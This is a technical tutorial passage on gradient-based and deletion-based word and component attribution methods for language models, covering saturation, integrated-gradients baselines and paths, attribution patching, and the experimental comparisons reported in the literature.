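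The factor in front is still the same for every word. The bracket compares the target logit with a weighted average of the other logits, so it can rank words differently than the target logit alone would, but only because it explains a different quantity.

The choice between probability and logit matters more for integrated gradients, because the factor changes along the path. Explaining the probability gives some steps far more weight than others and can change how the words are ranked. This fits the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, in which switching from the logit to the probability hardly affected BERT's gradient norms but made some of the integrated gradients much worse.

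Saturation can therefore distort a gradient ranking only if it happens inside the network, where different words pass through different units. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found widespread saturation inside an image classifier. They gradually brightened each image from black to its full intensity. The probability of the top class levelled off for all thirty randomly chosen images, in most cases at a fifth of full intensity. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too.

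The network assigned one photograph a probability of 0.9938 for "reflex camera", but most of the steep gradients were above and to the left of the camera. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They suggest that the gradients of important features flatten after the network has learned those features well. If so, a better model will not fix the problem. It is less clear how much this matters for text, since plain gradient norms identified planted tokens in BERT almost every time.

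### Two words that do the same job

Suppose the film classifier needs only one strong word of praise. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the strength of "best" and "unpredictable", and let the logit be

$$f=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

Both words are present, so $x_1=x_2=1$. Their sum is 2, past the point where the function becomes flat, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also fails, because deleting either "best" or "unpredictable" leaves the logit at $\min(1,1)=1$. The logit drops to 0 only when both words are deleted.

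Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros follow the line $x_1=x_2=\alpha$, on which the logit is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. The gradient for each word is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each word scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this kind to motivate DeepLIFT. The function is $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. At the actual input, it receives −1 and outputs 0. Its input changes by −2 and its output by −1, so DeepLIFT uses the ratio, 1/2, instead of the local slope of zero that an ordinary backward pass would use. Each word changes the ReLU's input by −1, which DeepLIFT multiplies by 1/2 to get −1/2 at the ReLU's output. Because that output is subtracted from 1, each word's contribution to the function is +1/2.

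The zeros are most damaging when a weaker word is present. Add 0.1 times the strength of "comedy" to the logit, and set that strength to 1 as well:

| Method | "best" | "unpredictable" | "comedy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first two methods assign importance only to "comedy". The leave-one-out scores are accurate measurements, since the model needs only one of the two words of praise. But a developer who reads them as contributions will conclude that the classifier relies on "comedy".

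Integrated gradients gives an input credit only if the slope for that input is nonzero somewhere on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. On the straight path from zero, $x_2$ is always larger, so its slope is zero and $x_1$ gets all the credit. Shapley values give each input half. DeepLIFT's usual rule, like integrated gradients, credits only the smaller input, so Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

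*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) addresses such flat paths in generative models by adding second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. This can help where the function curves at the input, but in the example of the two words of praise, the second derivatives are also zero at $x_1=x_2=1$.

### When the flat part dominates the integral

In these examples, the flat part of the path adds nothing to the scores. In a real network, the logit can also stay flat because the effects of different inputs cancel. If one step of the integration adds 0.3 to one word's score and −0.3 to another's, both scores change while the logit stays the same. When most of the path is flat, these canceling contributions can outweigh those from the part where the logit rose.

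Miglani and colleagues measured this on 2,500 images and three image classifiers, with 200 steps from a baseline of zeros. For each image, they found the point $\alpha^*$ at which the logit first passed 90 per cent of its total rise, and split the integral there:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^{\alpha^*}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha+(x_i-x'_i)\int_{\alpha^*}^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

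Completeness means that the scores from the flat part add up to only 10 per cent of the rise, although they were individually large. The table also gives cosine similarities, which equal 1 when two sets of scores have the same pattern.

| Average over images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of $\alpha^*$ on the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| L2 norm of flat-part scores divided by that of steep-part scores | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
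| Similarity of full scores to steep part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of full scores to flat part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The final explanation more closely resembled the part of the path where the logit barely changed than the part where the model reached its prediction.

Their correction, Split IG, stops the integral at $\alpha^*$. To test it, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels in one run and the lowest-ranked in another, and measured the area between the two output curves. This area, which is larger for a better ranking, rose from 0.249 to 0.284 on Inception-v3, from 0.146 to 0.171 on ResNet-50 and from 0.128 to 0.142 on VGG-19. The scores also changed less under slight noise, but they add up to only 90 per cent of the change in the logit. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also applies this idea to images, concentrating the integral where the output changes fastest.

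Saturation is extreme in BERT when the vector entering its first layer normalization is scaled up from a zero baseline. The normalization undoes any rescaling of that vector, so the logit stays the same on nearly the whole path. The logit's entire rise happens in a tiny stretch next to the baseline, and evenly spaced steps miss it. A different baseline avoids this problem.

Using more steps does not generally cure saturation, because it only brings the sum closer to the true integral, which includes the flat part. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on four families of language models. The numerical error settled at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen needed more, so the experiments used 1,000 for it. These numbers are well above the 20 to 300 steps that the method's inventors recommended.

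Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, replace the straight path with a curved one. For one connection between two components of GPT-2, they found gradients near zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method starts from the component's actual activation and, at each step, moves it in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output for a second, altered prompt. On six datasets, the connections it selected reproduced the model's behaviour up to 17.7 per cent better than those selected by earlier gradient methods. The formula still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so the scores need not add up to the change in output.

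### Saturation inside attention

Attention is one place where saturation affects some words and spares others. Consider one token that gathers information from the rest. Let $e_j$ be its attention score for token $j$, before the softmax, and $a_j$ the resulting weight. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial e_j}=a_i\,(\mathbf 1[i=j]-a_j)$$

where $\mathbf 1[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. If "best" has a weight of 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. None of the other derivatives is larger in size, so a small change in any score barely moves the weights.

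Some gradient still reaches "best" through its value vector. Other tokens copy this vector in proportion to the attention weight, so a weight of 0.99 lets almost all of that gradient through. The gradient shrinks in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the weights. Words that helped direct attention to "best" therefore get too little credit.

The gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a larger change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the softmax becomes a sigmoid if only one key changes. Suppose a token's score is 4.6 above its only competitor's, which gives it a weight of 0.99, and replacing its key would put the score 2.2 below the competitor's, for a weight of 0.10. The weight would fall by 0.89. Multiplying the initial gradient, 0.0099, by the change in score, 6.8, gives a fall of only 0.067, about a thirteenth of the true change.

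Tokens that carry the same information cause a different failure. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call it attention self-repair. Let $g_k$ be the slope of the logit $z$ with respect to the weight $a_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j}=g_j a_j(1-a_j)-\sum_{k\neq j}g_k a_k a_j$$

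The weights sum to 1, so $1-a_j$ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this yields

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j}=a_j\sum_{k\neq j}a_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

If every token with a sizeable weight affects the logit equally, the differences in the bracket are zero and so is the gradient. For example, three tokens might have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Blocking the first token's score shifts its weight to the second, and the output stays at 1. Blocking both scores shifts the weight to the third, and the output drops to 0. This is the same as the example of the two words of praise, but inside an attention layer. The softmax is not saturated here, since it responds most at a weight of 0.5.

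Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience, such as a cutoff at the top 1 per cent of attention weights. Their finding that blocking the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of blocking each separately is better evidence.

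### Correcting the backward pass through attention

Most of these corrections come from research on the internal components of language models rather than on words. This research uses activation patching as its reference method. Kramár and colleagues, for example, run a model on a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, then on the same prompt with Beijing instead. They copy one internal value from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and record how the probability of "Spain" changes. Testing each component takes a separate run, and a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron positions in a model like the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

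Attribution patching estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies each component's gradient by the difference between the component's values in the two runs, so it is gradient times input with a second prompt as the baseline. It therefore has the same saturation problem. Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys whose large true effects it estimated as tiny.

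They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. For a query, the procedure takes the query from the Beijing run, combines it with the keys from the Barcelona run and calculates the new weights. The estimated effect on the loss $\mathcal L$ is then

$$\sum_k\big(a_k^{\text{patched}}-a_k\big)\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a_k}$$

In the numerical example, this sum would use the true fall of 0.89 instead of 0.067. Keys need a similar calculation, and the whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The researchers tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and present the gains mostly as plots. On Pythia-12B, the fix removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components. The researchers also address an unrelated failure, in which direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, by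 averaging estimates that each ignore the gradient through one layer.

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help with self-repair. In the three-token example, the first token's weight changes by exactly −0.5 and the second's by exactly +0.5. The output has the same slope with respect to both weights, so the changes cancel and the estimate is still zero, which is correct for changing one score alone.

Edin and colleagues want to measure the joint effect instead. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass, in three ways. It treats the denominator of layer normalization as a constant, as Ali and colleagues had proposed. It halves gradients wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, because gradient times input counts such products twice. And it recalculates the attention weights at a temperature of 2, dividing the scores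 by 2 before the softmax to make the weights more even.

For example, with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and slopes of 1, 1 and 0, the formula for self-repair gives the first score a gradient of 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to 0.467 × 0.066, or about 0.031. Keeping the factor of 1/2 that the temperature adds to the derivative would leave about 0.015, which is still three times the original gradient.

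Edin and colleagues tested GIM's word scores on six datasets and seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B. Each figure measures how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked words are deleted, so higher is better.

| Method | Yes/no questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.28 |
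| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GIM without the constant normalization | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| GIM without the halving | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GIM without the temperature | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The change aimed at self-repair contributed least. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, removing it raised the score for fact checking from 0.51 to 0.62, though on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen it lowered the score for hate speech from 0.63 to 0.50. AttnLRP came close to GIM while using a softmax rule that Arras and colleagues showed to be equivalent to the ordinary derivative. An older version of LRP sends no relevance through the attention weights, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains. It therefore avoids the vanishing derivative, but it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. For word scores, normalization and multiplication seem to cause more of the error than saturated attention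 does.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method can find the components behind a behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On a second measure from the same benchmark, GIM had no clear advantage over integrated gradients.

### Errors from the rest of the network

Correcting one operation at a time may not be enough. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output as a whole. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises later in the network.

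They therefore add the next term of the Taylor series. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

$$g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

One extra backward pass computes the new term without constructing $H$. For large changes, the method divides $\delta$ into several steps and applies the formula at each. The table gives the error, in per cent, on the five attention heads with the largest true effects. In the names task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

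| Task | Plain attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

Five steps nearly eliminate the error in two of the rows but barely reduce it for factual recall. On Pythia, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step version on the smaller models, but on Llama-3.1-8B they would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

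GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang say this is because its developers designed it for connections, not single components. The comparison also puts GIM at a disadvantage because it measures true effects by changing one component at a time, while GIM is meant to estimate what happens when several change together. The comparison left out the fix by Kramár and colleagues, so it doesn't show that recomputing the softmax is useless.

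*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs activation patching on a small sample of components to measure the errors in their attribution patching estimates, then uses those errors to correct the estimates for the other components.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking of components instead of deriving it from a gradient at one point. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ top-ranked components and blends the rest towards their values from a second prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. Because many components change at once, the training can account for the effect of losing two components that can substitute for each other. The method leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and it also beat GIM in the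 paper's own tests.

These scores measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer a subset of components retains. Arora and colleagues point out that a subset can show a stronger preference than the complete model, so a score far above 1 is not simply a sign of greater faithfulness. Because the method learns one ranking for a whole task from many pairs of prompts, it cannot directly replace a heat map of a single film review.

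## Choosing a baseline and a path through embedding space

Integrated gradients avoid a flat spot at the input by starting from a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline the researcher picks. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid input and looks to people like the absence of objects. However, a pixel that is already black does not change along the path, so it always scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses image classifiers to discuss what each baseline assumes about a "missing" feature. Text has no agreed equivalent of the black picture.

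### Candidates for "nothing"

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended using a vector of zeros for every word as the baseline, though they admitted that no real text produces such an input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the length of a completely unimportant word's vector would approach zero. They gave no measurements to support this. Their text models were a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM translator.

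The argument is weaker for BERT, where layer normalization makes the length of a word's embedding matter only relative to the position and segment vectors added to it. A baseline that sets the whole sum to zero produces the flat path described earlier, but one that sets only the word's embedding to zero leaves the position vector in place, so the direction of the sum changes along the path.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that zeroing a vector assumes that zeros carry no information. They instead learn a replacement vector together with a small classifier, which is trained to hide as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. But this training optimizes the vector only to help preserve predictions, so the vector need not be neutral.

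Padding tokens, which fill up short texts, may be a poor stand-in for "no word here" because models normally ignore them and so are unlikely to learn what they mean in the middle of a sentence. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, warns that the untrained padding embedding could happen to lie very close to that of a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training changes the padding embedding. All three researchers prefer the mask token.

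During pretraining, BERT learns to predict random words hidden behind the mask token. Enguehard argues that the mask should therefore be about equally close to every word. But a mask still indicates that a word is missing, which is different from having no word there. For example, in "the year 's [mask] and most unpredictable comedy", BERT may well infer a word of praise from the context.

Unlike the mask token, the unknown-word token occurs in BERT's training on the task, but it stands for a word outside the vocabulary, and a classifier could learn something from the presence of rare words. The average of all embeddings belongs to no token, and it may not be neutral for the model.

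### How the baseline changes the ranking

Suppose a logit is the dot product of two word embeddings, the same operation that attention uses to compare queries with keys. Let "best" have the embedding $a=(2,1)$ and "comedy" the embedding $b=(1,2)$, so that the logit is 4. If both words start from the same baseline $c$, the scores are

$$\text{IG}_{\text{best}}=(a-c)\cdot\frac{b+c}{2}\qquad \text{IG}_{\text{comedy}}=(b-c)\cdot\frac{a+c}{2}$$

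This is because the gradient for "best" is the current position of "comedy", which averages $(b+c)/2$ along the path.

| Baseline $c$ | Logit at baseline | "best" | "comedy" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two words tie with a baseline of zeros, but either can rank first with another baseline, because the gap between their scores is $(a-b)\cdot c$. The ranking depends on the baseline $c$ because the words interact. If the logit were a sum of separate terms, computed in the same way for each word, changing the baseline would shift every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

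Integrated gradients explain why a model's output on a text differs from its output on a baseline, so the choice of baseline changes what is explained. A baseline of mask tokens represents a row of words to be guessed, padding tokens represent something like an empty text, and unknown-word tokens represent a text of unreadable words. A developer has to decide which comparison is useful before asking which word ranks first.

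### Why the output at the baseline should be near zero

If the baseline's output is near zero, completeness means that the scores divide up the whole output for the text, and a reader can ignore the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output for sequences made up of mask or padding tokens:

| Sequence length | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
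| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For a film review with a logit of 2.3, a baseline output of 0.80 would leave only 1.5 to attribute to the words. The mask does much better at 25 tokens but has almost no advantage at one token.

Some of these outputs exceed 1, so they cannot be probabilities. If they are logits, an output near zero is not neutral in itself, because adding 5 to the logits of both classes changes no prediction. The neutral point is a difference of zero between the two logits, which gives each class a probability of 50 per cent.

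Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, because a near-zero output is not sufficient. They point out that tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can reduce a network's score for "elephant" to zero. If the altered picture were the baseline, the explanation would include features of the microscope.

### Between two words there is usually no word

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, whose embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. The midpoint of a straight line from the mask embedding to the embedding of "best" is the average of the two, which matches a real token's embedding only by coincidence. The model never received such vectors during training, so its gradients there may not be meaningful. Integrated gradients also changes all the word embeddings at once, so the midpoint for the film review is a sequence of eight such averages.

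Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far these paths stray from the vocabulary $V$. For a path with points $w^1,\dots,w^m$, their word-approximation error is the average distance to the nearest real word:

$$\text{WAE}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\min_{v\in V}\lVert w^k-v\rVert$$

Discretized integrated gradients (DIG) bends the path towards real words. It starts at the word to be explained and chooses an "anchor" from that word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. If any of the anchor's numbers lies outside the range between the word's value and the baseline's, DIG replaces it with the word's value moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline. It then repeats the search from the anchor until the path has enough points.

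For example, let the word be (4, 2), the baseline (0, 0) and $m$ equal to 4. A neighbouring word at (3, 3) can keep its first number, because 3 lies between 0 and 4. Its second number is too high, so it becomes 2 − 2/4, or 1.5, and the path goes through (3, 1.5). One version of the method, Greedy, picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment. The other, MaxCount, picks the neighbour with the most numbers already in range. The final score multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next one:

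$$\text{DIG}_i=\sum_j\sum_k\frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\,(x^{k+1}_{i,j}-x^k_{i,j})$$

The adjusted points are usually not words either, as the example shows. On SST-2, the best version reduced the word-approximation error from 0.302 to 0.173 for BERT and from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Sanyal and Ren tested DistilBERT, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews, SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. They used padding as the baseline and evaluated the explanations with three measures based on the top-ranked 20 per cent of words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when those words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so lower is better. Log-odds is the change in the logarithm of the probability when a filler replaces those words, so more negative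 is better.

"Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models" reports that DIG beat the older gradient methods in eight of the nine settings on all three measures, but its tables do not fully support this. On BERT, at least one older method had a better sufficiency score on every dataset.

A control experiment in the DIG paper also casts doubt on the explanation. For DistilBERT on IMDB, ordinary integrated gradients had a log-odds score of −0.446 and the best version of DIG had −0.878, where lower is better. Choosing anchors at random from the entire vocabulary gave −0.834, so the search for neighbours added little. On SST-2, adding points to the path cut the integral's error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent but worsened the log-odds from −1.259 to −1.181. Human judges preferred DIG's heat maps on two of the model-dataset pairs, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

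Sinha Roy and Kundu worried that such a path can go far from both endpoints. Their uniform version, UDIG, first places evenly spaced points on the straight line from the mask to the word. For each point, it finds the nearest real words, chooses an anchor with Greedy or MaxCount, and adjusts the anchor as DIG does. This limits how far the path can bend from the line.

UDIG mostly beat DIG and ordinary integrated gradients on DistilBERT and BERT with the same three datasets. Its lead was small on questions about short passages. With half the words removed, its comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for ordinary integrated gradients.

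Neither bent path gave an accurate integral in these experiments. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was 15 to 31 per cent for UDIG and 30 to 110 per cent for DIG. The inventors of integrated gradients aimed for a gap of 5 per cent. For DIG on DistilBERT and SST-2, Sanyal and Ren had reported an average error below 5 per cent, but Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median of 33 per cent. It is unclear why the figures differ so much.

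### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard thinks that the larger problem is moving all the words together, since a sentence of half-words may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) keep every other word fixed and move only one. If $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by the mask, then

$$\text{SIG}_{i,j}=(x_{i,j}-\bar x_{i,j})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\bar x^{\,i}+\alpha(x-\bar x^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\,d\alpha$$

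The method adds these values up over the embedding numbers $j$, then divides every word's total by the same constant. Enguehard notes that completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j\text{SIG}_{i,j}=f(x)-f(\bar x^{\,i})$$

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score of word $i$, with the mask as the replacement. Dividing all the scores by the same constant does not change their order. So, apart from numerical error, SIG ranks words exactly as leave-one-out does, and the path does not affect the result. For the film review, SIG with 50 steps needs 400 gradient evaluations to approximate what nine ordinary runs of the model give exactly. On IMDB, explaining 2,000 reviews with BERT took about five days on one graphics processor.

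SIG therefore has the same weakness as leave-one-out. In the earlier example of two redundant words of praise, it would give both words a score of zero.

### Separating the path from the baseline

DIG used padding, while SIG and UDIG used the mask, so their published gains could come from the token instead of the path. Enguehard ran several methods with both tokens, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The UDIG column comes from Sinha Roy and Kundu and the rest from Enguehard.

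| Model and dataset | IG, padding | DIG, padding | IG, mask | DIG, mask | UDIG, mask | SIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.389 | 0.473 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.293 | 0.392 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.186 | 0.297 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.191 | 0.364 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.331 |
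| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.280 | 0.390 |

When both methods used the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients beat DIG in every row, and also on RoBERTa. They also beat UDIG throughout, although the two papers used different samples of reviews. Sinha Roy and Kundu missed this because they compared UDIG with integrated gradients that used padding as the baseline; their SST-2 figures for integrated gradients are identical to those of Sanyal and Ren. Changing the baseline token improved the scores more than moving the path closer to real words did.

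However, the tests may favour the mask. If a test replaces important words with masks, a method that uses the mask as its baseline measures nearly the same thing as the test. In Enguehard's log-odds results, the filler used in the test seems to have changed along with the baseline. Gradient times input uses no chosen baseline, so its ranking should be the same in both sets of experiments. Yet its log-odds score for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes was −0.806 in the padding experiments and −0.438 in the mask experiments. The table uses comprehensiveness because gradient times input scored 0.143 on that measure in both.

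The bias is strongest for SIG, which scores each word by how much removing that word alone changes the model's output. The test then removes the top-scoring words, so SIG's good results mostly show that the effects of removing single words roughly add up. This may also be why its comprehensiveness hardly changed when Enguehard switched from the mask to padding.

Other evidence on the mask is mixed. In the planted-shortcut experiments of Bastings and colleagues, which delete nothing, integrated gradients had higher precision with the mask than with padding in eight of nine settings on BERT. But *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) found the mask consistently the worst of four baselines.

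One group of researchers studied a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is, using tweets, film reviews and stories about verbal aggression. They compared four baselines (zeros, padding, the mask and the average embedding), with 300 integration steps, and tested each baseline's word ranking by removing words. The differences were small, but statistically significant for the mask. They chose zeros, partly because the model's output at that baseline was usually closest to zero. An output near zero makes sense as a criterion for this model because zero is a neutral rating on its scale.

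They also found that SIG, with a baseline of zeros, improved on ordinary integrated gradients only in comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per text instead of 0.45. Their results conflict with Enguehard's large gains from the mask on RoBERTa, and the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The mask is a reasonable first choice for a BERT classifier, but a developer should repeat the analysis with at least one other baseline before relying on the top-ranked word.

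### Models that have no token for absence

GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models are autoregressive. They predict each token from the ones before it and are not trained to fill in a mask. For such models, Enguehard suggests padding as the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers usually reuse its end-of-text marker, but that marker carries a meaning.

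Papers therefore use different baselines. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a baseline of zeros and 50 steps along the path to find which parts of a prompt lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify it as a test. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, uses the embedding of a single space. Models have at least seen spaces in training, but a space is still text, so it doesn't represent the absence of text.

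Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined a path that starts from all-zero embeddings. They used a prompt for which Llama-3.2-1B predicts the word "liberal", apparently because of the earlier word "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the first few tokens. When the embeddings were at 1 per cent of their full size, the gradients were large and decayed roughly exponentially from the start of the text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

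They recommend the gradient at the actual input, which needs no baseline and, in their setup, a twentieth of the computation. However, they based their diagnosis on one prompt and judged the result by whether it highlighted the word a person would expect. They also took the norm of each token's integrated gradients instead of the usual sum, so positive and negative contributions could not cancel. The plain gradient is not a safe alternative either, since its norm barely beat chance on the same model in the verb test of Arras and colleagues. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution scores to steer language models, found integrated gradients with a masked or zero baseline more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input.

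Real texts can take the place of an artificial baseline. *XU-RS* (2026) does this with a method called expected gradients, to explain a measure of a language model's uncertainty about medical exam questions. It draws a reference prompt $B$ at random from the training questions, picks a random point on the line to the actual prompt $X$, and averages over many such draws:

$$\text{EG}=\mathbb E_{B,\alpha}\Big[(X-B)\odot\nabla f\big(B+\alpha(X-B)\big)\Big]$$

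Here $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The scores compare the prompt with typical questions, which is easier to interpret than a comparison with zeros. But the method has to cut or pad each reference to the length of the prompt, and it then blends tokens at the same position, such as the fifth token of each. Although the endpoints are nearly real texts, the points between them still don't correspond to words.

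Developers can also train a model with masks from the start, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does, so that it learns a representation of absence. Diffusion language models already have such a representation because they write by gradually filling in masked positions. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares such a model's internal activations under the real prompt and a fully masked prompt, with the text generated so far held fixed. It integrates between the two sets of activations at each stage of writing, so the scores can show when a prompt token starts to push the model towards its final text and when it holds the model back.

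## Explaining a prediction by deleting words

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP give the model only whole tokens, so they avoid the blends of words that cause problems for integrated gradients. They need only the model's output, so they also work on commercial systems that provide nothing else. An early paper on the idea, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), erases words, phrases or parts of the network's internal state and measures the effect on the output. However, deleting words produces a different text, which often does not make sense.

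### What happens to the film review

Leave-one-out produces eight altered texts, including "the year 's and most unpredictable comedy", which omits "best". If that deletion lowers the positive logit from 2.3 to 1.5, "best" scores 0.8. If the logit is 2.2 without "comedy", that word scores 0.1.

LIME deletes several words at once. In the original version by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the program picks a random number of words and then a random set of that size. It might produce "the year and unpredictable comedy", then "best comedy", and so on for thousands of texts. In the linear fit, each text has the weight

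$$\pi(z)=e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}\qquad D=1-\sqrt{m/8}$$

Here $m$ is the number of words left, $D$ is the cosine distance from the full review, and the user sets the width $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$, a text with seven words left has a weight of 0.94, one with four words 0.25, and one with a single word 0.001. Ribeiro and colleagues then select a few words with the absolute-value penalty described earlier and fit those words' weights by least squares. The default software uses ridge regression instead, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). Ridge regression penalizes squared weights, so it shrinks them without setting any to exactly zero.

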